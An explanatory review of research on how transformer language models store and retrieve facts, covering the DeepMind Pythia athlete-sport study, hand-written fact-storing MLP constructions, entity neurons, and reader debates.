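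The team tested the argument on trained networks but left the results out of the fourth post. In the main post, Nanda and colleagues mention a toy model that maps pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. They knew all of its data and could generate as much as they liked, yet found it no easier to interpret than Pythia. They refer readers to the fourth post for this work, but it contains no trained models. Lawrence Chan, commenting as LawrenceC, asked whether part of the post was missing. In an edit dated 5 January 2024, he added that the team had privately confirmed that they ran several toy experiments and left them out because the results were uniformly negative.

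These experiments are useful evidence because random labels rule out hints in the names, and unlimited data removes the limit of 1,500 facts. But without details of the networks and methods, outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was. Failing to find a storage scheme is also weaker evidence than showing that none exists.

### Writing the storage by hand

Later researchers tried to write weights that store arbitrary facts, rather than taking a trained network apart. If a hand-written network could store as much as a trained one of the same size, people would understand at least one efficient way to store facts. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes an early attempt that fell somewhat short. A small network trained on a random table of bits stored about 2 bits per parameter, in a solution spread fairly evenly over all its neurons, while the best hand-written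 construction stored 1.58.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, wrote weights for a single gated MLP layer, a type common in newer models. Each of its neurons computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one of them (the gate) through a non-linear function, and multiplies the two. Their simplest example stores a number h(i, j) for every ordered pair of different tokens i and j. The input has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Neuron i has a ReLU gate that reads position i, so it is the only neuron switched on. Its other sum has weight 0 on position i and weight −h(i, j) on position j. The output is therefore

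1 × [0 × 1 + (−h(i, j)) × (−1)] = h(i, j)

The first token selects a row of the weight matrix and the second selects a column. The matrix is literally the lookup table.

For more general inputs, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate weights at random. Each fact then gives one linear equation in the remaining weights, and with enough weights the equations have a solution for almost any set of inputs. To save space, the neurons produce only a short code for each answer, and a random linear map expands the code to full size. Random maps roughly preserve the geometry of a set of vectors even in few dimensions, so the code's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

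This is close to the best any method can do. Choosing one of 1,024 answers takes 10 bits, so F facts with F possible answers need on the order of F log F bits, however a network stores them. Dugan and colleagues found that their construction grew with the number of facts at the same rate as a trained layer, but needed about 20 times as many parameters. Training both parts of the construction with gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, reduced this to about 4 times as many.

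However, this construction is very different from Pythia. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues report that a one-layer transformer used the hand-written facts reliably only after several changes, including removing the residual connections. Pythia's lookup runs through five layers that all read from and write to the residual stream.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, gives a simpler construction that is closer to one of the DeepMind team's ideas. It uses a classical scheme called a Hebbian memory, which compares a query with every stored key and returns the sum of the stored values, each weighted by its key's similarity to the query. In the basic version, randomly chosen neurons approximate the square of the ordinary similarity between two vectors.

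The square solves the problem of names that share tokens. Suppose the memory stores Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players, and each name is the sum of two unrelated token vectors, scaled to length 1. A name has similarity 1 with itself, ½ with a name that shares one token in the same position, and 0 with a name that shares none.

| Query | Sum of similarities | Sum of squared similarities |
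|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Michael Duncan | ½ + ½ = 1 | ¼ + ¼ = ½ |

The square lets a threshold separate the real player from the invented name, which would otherwise get the same score. This is essentially hash and lookup within a single layer, since random neurons first break the linear structure of the name and a sum over stored codes then retrieves the fact. The example shows that such a mechanism can work, but not that Pythia uses it.

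The best version of the construction needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) also prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory with a suitable measure of similarity. This holds whatever the weights are, so it doesn't identify the scheme that training found. The lookup-table description of a neuron has the same limitation. Garcia and colleagues leave the question of how pretrained language models store facts to future work.

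### A challenge to match trained networks

In 2026 Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq made the problem a public challenge. A network receives two tokens and must return the label randomly assigned to that pair, much as in the DeepMind team's unpublished experiments. Entrants may not use gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser, because the method for choosing the weights is supposed to explain how the network stores the facts. Linsefors and Bushnaq also found that a network stored at least as many facts when they replaced attention with a plain sum of the two token embeddings. This fits the effective model of Pythia, in which early attention mostly just adds up the parts of a name.

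Their own entry gives each label a set of ReLU neurons, and the sets of different labels overlap. The weights keep all of a label's neurons off whenever that label is correct, so the correct label scores exactly zero. Each neuron has a negative connection to every label it belongs to, so a wrong label scores below zero if at least one of its neurons is on. They used inactive neurons to mark the correct label because ReLU turns every negative input into zero, whereas active neurons can take many different values.

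Suppose one neuron's labels cover the pairs (A, x), (A, y) and (B, z). The frequent token A gets weight −1, the leftover tokens B and z get 0, and all other tokens get +1. The neuron is off for (A, x), because −1 + 1 = 0, and for (B, z), because 0 + 0 = 0. It is on for (C, x), because 1 + 1 = 2. But it is also off for (A, w), which may have a different label. Each label therefore needs several neurons, so that another one can correct the mistake.

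When only 90% accuracy was required, this construction stored about 9.7 times fewer facts than a trained network of the same size. At 100% accuracy, the gap was larger and grew with the size of the network. A version with hand-written input weights and trained output weights stored about 3.5 times fewer facts at either level of accuracy.

The trained weights also looked different from the hand-written input weights, which are all −1, 0 or 1. They formed three blurred clusters when the network stored as many facts as the construction, and spread out much further when it was filled to capacity. Trained networks also seemed to identify labels by patterns of active neurons, the reverse of the hand-written scheme. So even a construction that closed the gap in capacity might not describe what training produces. Linsefors and Bushnaq give an extreme example in which the network has one more neuron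 than there are input tokens. The first token switches off all but one of the ordinary neurons, and the second writes the label into that neuron as a number. This stores every possible pair perfectly, but they consider it very unlike what trained networks learn.

Bushnaq soon reported in the comments that AI agents set to work on the challenge with Dan Braun had closed the gap in capacity, with hand-written solutions about as good as trained networks and sometimes slightly better. He did not describe the solutions, and had moved the agents on to finding ones whose weights and neuron patterns also resemble those of trained networks. The result is evidence against the claim that efficient memorisation can't follow a rule someone could write down, which is one way to read the fourth post. It doesn't affect the narrower claim about meaningful intermediate features.

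### What an explanation would be good for

A reader who experimented with the challenge asked what such an explanation would be for, and suggested three uses: adding facts, removing them cleanly, and finding them among a model's weights. Bushnaq replied that all three would be ideal, but that finding them mattered most. If much of a language model consists of memorised facts, researchers who could recognise them would find the rest less confusing.

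Editing facts may not require a full explanation of how they are stored. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to look up who wrote each book in a separate, fixed MLP layer, then replaced that layer with one that stored a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, this method scored 0.999 on a measure of editing that also counts whether the other facts survive, while the best existing method scored 0.550. They produced the replacement layers by ordinary training, so the method relied on keeping the facts in one place and didn't require understanding how the layer stored them. In Pythia, by contrast, the facts are spread across five layers, alongside whatever else those layers do.

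Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLP layers as a black box that turns names into multi-token embeddings, much as researchers already treat the token embedding table. Researchers would then study how these embeddings represent facts, using probes and sparse autoencoders, which decompose a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Describing these layers as a lookup table is more reasonable than describing a whole language model that way, because the table would need entries only for the names of known entities, a far smaller set than all possible texts. Nanda and colleagues also expect most of the computation that matters for practical questions, including those about alignment, to happen in the middle and late layers. Even so, they lowered their expectations for forms of interpretability that depend on fully reverse-engineering a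 model.

### Do early layers only read nearby text?

The black-box approach is safer if the early layers do little besides combine nearby tokens. In the fifth post, the team tested this on arbitrary passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. They cut each passage to its last few tokens and compared the residual stream at the final token with its value in the full passage. After subtracting the average vector, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

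With five tokens of context, the similarity in the earliest layers was above 0.9 but often below 0.95. A similarity of 0.9 means that the two versions share about 81% (0.9²) of their information, so even these layers use some information from further back. Nanda and colleagues say the effect drops off gradually between layers 0 and 10 of 32. Even just after layer 0, five tokens gave a much higher similarity than the current token alone, so the effect doesn't arise merely because each layer changes the current token's vector only a little.

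Similarity varied widely between tokens, which the averages do not show. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, it was extremely high for ordinary words and word fragments, lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and substantially lower for punctuation. The team guesses that the model must combine word fragments before it can do much else with them, but can start collecting information about a clause at its comma straight away.

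A reader objected that the graph does not show layers specialising by distance. The curves for five and ten tokens of context fell almost together, and both fell most in the early layers. The reader took this to suggest that attention to tokens more than ten places back also happens mostly in the early layers. A co-author replied that five and ten tokens both count as short range, typically within the same sentence, and that the hypothesis is that early layers attend less to tokens a hundred places back. The reader answered that the post should then have included longer contexts, and suggested measuring directly how far back each head attends.

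The objection is fair, because a test that stops at ten tokens can't distinguish a range of twenty tokens from a range of a hundred. The advice about names depends less on this test than on the earlier finding that Pythia can recall most athletes' sports from the name alone. The early layers draw on more distant text for punctuation and common words, so a black box that receives only the last few tokens would leave out more of what those layers do in these cases.

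## How did readers respond, and what has later research found?

Commenting on the main post by Nanda and colleagues, Lawrence Chan agreed that memorisation is a reason for pessimism about fully reverse-engineering language models. He offered canary strings as a purer example than athletes' sports. These are random character sequences that people put into documents to check later whether a model trained on them, and some models can reproduce the strings. No general property helps to predict the next character of such a string, so researchers have no macrofeature to find. Chan suggested studying more toy models of memorisation. Later researchers did so with hand-written fact storage, which Garcia and colleagues describe as "constructive, rather than mechanistic" interpretability.

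### Does reasoning depend on memorised facts?

Chan hoped that uninterpretable memorisation would not matter much for safety, because perhaps no interesting cognition depends heavily on it. Researchers might be unable to explain how a model stores the facts behind a dangerous capability, or even to list them all, but they could still recognise the circuits that use those facts. He compared this to an older argument from MIRI, an AI safety research institute, that tree search and self-play training mostly explain how the Go program AlphaGo plays.

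This hope is close to the team's own recommendation to treat the lookup layers as a black box. Nanda and colleagues note in a footnote that, without understanding the lookup, it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact these layers add. As a partial answer, they suggest measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for. A large gap would show up in this average, but a rare fact that matters could easily be missed.

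Later work gives Chan's hope some support. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes a way to separate the weights used mainly for memorisation from those used for general computation. Changing a model's weights slightly in a direction it uses for many texts raises its average loss steeply, which means the loss has high curvature there. The average loss barely changes when only a few memorised passages depend on the direction. Goodfire's researchers estimated the curvature from a sample of training text and removed the flattest directions from some of the weight matrices. Accuracy on pure memorisation tasks fell to between 3% and 16% of its original level, while logical reasoning stayed intact or improved slightly.

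Goodfire's test on image classifiers is closest to the pure memorisation that the DeepMind team wrote about. The researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, which no rule could predict. Their edit, which didn't require an explanation of how the network stored these labels, reduced the share that the classifiers reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. It also raised the share of the same images that they labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%.

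Factual recall was between the two extremes, though closer to memorisation, and arithmetic also got much worse. In one word problem, the edited language model set out the right steps but got the final calculation wrong. This complicates Chan's hope, because a model can reason in a way researchers understand and still depend on memorised results at individual steps.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, also report a partial separation. Disabling the components of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had linked to recall lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the components they had linked to reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. This is weak evidence, since they used only 30 prompts of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five prompts. They conclude that early layers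 favour recall and later layers favour reasoning, but their cross-validated results fit this poorly, since layers 1 and 2 came out as specialised for reasoning and layers 19 and 25 (of 28) for recall.

### Could editing a fact show where the model stores it?

Roger Dearnaley proposed finding where the model stores a fact by changing that fact. Researchers would start from Pythia's weights and retrain MLP layers 2 to 6 on the full list of athletes and sports, with one athlete's sport altered. A penalty on weight changes would keep the edit as small as possible. The weights that changed would show how widely the model spreads that fact. Dearnaley suggested repeating this for the same athlete, for many others, and for an unrelated fact such as a shirt number. He expected the results to distinguish single-step detokenisation from hashing, and perhaps to detect a scheme like bagging, which combines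 many weak classifiers by voting.

Nanda replied that the proposal resembled ROME, the fact-editing method from Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper. According to Nanda, later work showed that ROME inserts a "louder" fact that drowns out the original rather than editing it. Optimisation rewards only the model's output, so it can either change the stored fact or add something in another layer that cancels the old fact and supplies a new one. The penalty in Dearnaley's proposal doesn't remove this problem, because adding a new signal may require smaller changes than rewriting an old one.

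Retraining can also damage facts that nobody meant to change. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that training a model on new individuals rapidly corrupts the associations already stored in its MLP layers. Dearnaley's full list of athletes would protect the other sports, but not the athletes' teams, shirt numbers or anything else missing from the list. Some of the weight changes might therefore reflect this unintended damage.

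Editing might be more useful for testing one reader's suggestion that models memorise facts through coincidences, as people do with mnemonics. If a model stored one fact as a function of another, editing the second should also disturb the first, even when the two are otherwise unrelated. The reader also wondered whether researchers could extract such mnemonics from a model, and whether they would differ from human ones.

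### The 3Blue1Brown lesson

The project reached a wider audience in August 2024 through 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's series of mathematics lessons. The main post now opens with a greeting to readers who come from the series. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) introduces the DeepMind work and then builds an MLP layer that stores the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

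They assume that "first name Michael", "last name Jordan" and "basketball" are three nearly perpendicular directions in the model's vector space. One neuron then computes the same logical AND that the DeepMind team used to explain why the lookup needs a non-linear step. When the neuron is active, it adds the basketball direction to the vector. Its output weights could also add directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23.

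Because this neuron can output several facts at once, the lesson's example amounts to single-step detokenisation in which people don't share neurons. In Pythia, however, the team found that different facts about Jordan relied on different neurons and that several layers built up the AND, so the lesson shows how a layer could store such a fact but not how Pythia stores it.

Sanderson and Sun similarly warn that individual neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature like Michael Jordan, and they introduce superposition as a possible reason. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The video illustrated this with 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, supposedly all between 89 and 91 degrees apart. The written version corrects this example because the code had a mistake, and Sanderson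 no longer thinks so many vectors can all be that close to perpendicular. A viewer, Nick Yoder, calculated that a tolerance of five degrees leaves far more room, enough for well over 40 billion directions in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions.

This geometry explains how a model can represent more things than it has dimensions, but not how neurons compute "basketball" from the two parts of a name, the question the DeepMind team was trying to answer.

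### Would sparse autoencoders have helped?

Nanda and colleagues did most of their work before sparse autoencoders became popular and didn't try them. They wrote that they would probably try them if they started again, but guessed that the tools would not explain the lookup.

Their reason was that a sparse autoencoder describes what a vector represents, while they wanted to know how the weights compute it. Researchers can understand a feature that corresponds to a single neuron through that neuron's GELU alone. But if a feature is spread over thousands of neurons, any of them can affect it through its own GELU, so in theory researchers need to understand them all. Knowing a layer's input and output features doesn't solve that problem.

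The team expected a sparse autoencoder to find features for the first name, the last name and the sport. An extremely wide one might also find a feature for "is Michael Jordan", which Chan agreed was likely for famous people. He was less sure what one could find for a canary string. Probes had shown the sport becoming clearer gradually, so the team didn't expect a sport feature to appear suddenly after one layer, though that would have been a major clue.

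Transcoders address part of this problem, and Nanda later named them as an alternative worth pursuing. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP layer that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Each feature has its own non-linearity, so researchers can follow a connection from one feature to another without going through every original neuron. However, they are then studying the substitute, which only approximates the original layer.

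Anthropic's attribution graphs from 2025 use transcoders whose features can write to several later layers at once. One graph covers the same prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. These graphs can show which features lead to an answer, but they tend to merge repeated steps. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each strengthening the next, while the newer kind produced features in only one early layer. Merging steps makes a graph easier to read, but the DeepMind team wanted to explain the gradual build-up over five layers in Pythia. The mechanisms in the graphs are also only hypotheses, which researchers have to check by intervening on the original model.

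### How models recognise unfamiliar names

Anthropic's graphs also cover names that a model doesn't know. They suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default and that features for familiar names suppress this default. Two members of the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had already studied how models handle unfamiliar names, with Ferrando and Obeso, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024).

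The study used existing sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features worked for all four types of entity and appeared in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one of them activated on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling, and on an invented film called *20 Angry Men*.

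The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding the features' directions to the residual stream of the chat version of the model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse almost every question about unknown entities, and could make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The interventions were large, about twice the size of the residual stream vector, but the researchers compared their effects with those of random features. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

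Ferrando and colleagues also repeated the DeepMind team's circuit analysis on both Gemma models and found a similar circuit. The later heads, which extract attributes from the name, attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names, which would stop the heads from extracting facts. This result may be related to the DeepMind team's finding that MLP layer 1 in Pythia seems to help later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete.

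These results support the view that newer models use broadly the same circuit. They also fit the team's guess about sparse autoencoders, which here showed whether the model recognises a name but not how its MLP layers look up the facts.

### Single neurons for famous entities

The clearest challenge to the picture of widely spread storage comes from the single neurons, or "entity cells", that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B. To find them, they put each of the 200 names into varied phrases, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They measured every MLP neuron on the last token of the name, in standard deviations from its usual activation, and ranked the neurons by

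score = (average activation)² / spread across the phrases

A neuron that averages 6 with a spread of 1 scores 36, while one with the same average and a spread of 3 scores 12. Neurons that respond both strongly and consistently therefore rank highest. For 99% of the names, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

The researchers then multiplied the activation of each neuron by values down to −3. Doing this to Barack Obama's neuron reduced a measure of recall about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. This is the test of selective damage that 131 of the neurons passed. However, multiplying by −3 reverses the sign of a neuron's activation and triples its size, which is more disruptive than removing the neuron's contribution. A large effect therefore doesn't show that the model would lose the facts if the neuron's activation were set to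 zero.

Yona and colleagues strengthened the case with a second test. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector for an entity, and then activated one entity's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, meaning that the first token of a correct answer was among its five most likely continuations. The model succeeded on 63.3% of them with the correct entity's neuron activated, compared with 1.8% with another entity's neuron and 1.8% with the average vector alone. The researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity from a range of values, which they acknowledge may make the result too optimistic.

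The table shows how many entities passed each test in five of the models. An entity passed the second test if its correct answer became clearly more probable when the researchers activated up to five of its neurons.

| Model | Passed the damage test (of 200) | Also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
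| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some neurons are shared between entities. The published list gives the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and for Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end with the same word, so these neurons may partly respond to that word. But the neuron for Paris also responds to the city's name in other scripts, so responding to a particular word can't fully explain every neuron.

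The results don't directly contradict the DeepMind team's test of several facts, which covered a different model and only one person. Many of the 200 entities are places or films with one-word names, such as Paris or *Frozen*, which may not require the model to combine tokens. Others do, including Will Smith and Michael Jackson, and the neuron for each passed the damage test. For such names, Qwen2.5-7B seems to have a single neuron that influences access to more than one fact, which the team did not find in Pythia.

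The two studies also address different questions. Yona and colleagues describe their neurons as access points to facts that the model stores elsewhere in a distributed form. A neuron that identifies Obama could be an intermediate step between his name and those facts, but it would not explain how later neurons turn that identity into his wife's name. Nanda and colleagues had considered a scheme with one neuron per entity, which would be interpretable, but thought it highly inefficient. A model might still dedicate a neuron to each of a few hundred very famous names while storing thousands of lesser-known athletes in another way. Nobody has yet run the same tests on both groups in one model.

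### Nanda's retrospective

LessWrong, the forum where the series also appeared, holds an annual review of how well older posts have held up. In the review of posts from 2023, Nanda wrote that the project had been a good idea at the outset, but that its results were fairly negative and it had taken much longer than it should have. Nanda admitted to bias but still considered it one of the most trustworthy studies of factual recall. Nanda also thought two of its techniques deserved wider use: using probes to distinguish layers that introduce information from layers that only amplify it, and building probes from the model's own weights.

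Another reviewer was more favourable, writing that the series' many small experiments were useful for building intuitions about how neural networks compute, although they had not produced a comprehensive theory. The reviewer thought the experiments were well chosen because they were informative even without fitting into one coherent account.

Nanda had seen little work build on the project beyond "a few scattered examples". Ferrando and colleagues built on it, though two of them came from the original team. Miller and colleagues also did, using the sports circuit to test how much circuit evaluations depend on the method of ablation. Both groups built on the circuit analysis rather than on the attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron.

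The project influenced Nanda's own direction. The review describes it as a useful reason to move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and towards other approaches, such as transcoders. Nanda added that this conclusion was also based on other evidence, and was less sure whether the project had changed the minds of researchers Nanda doesn't mentor or manage.
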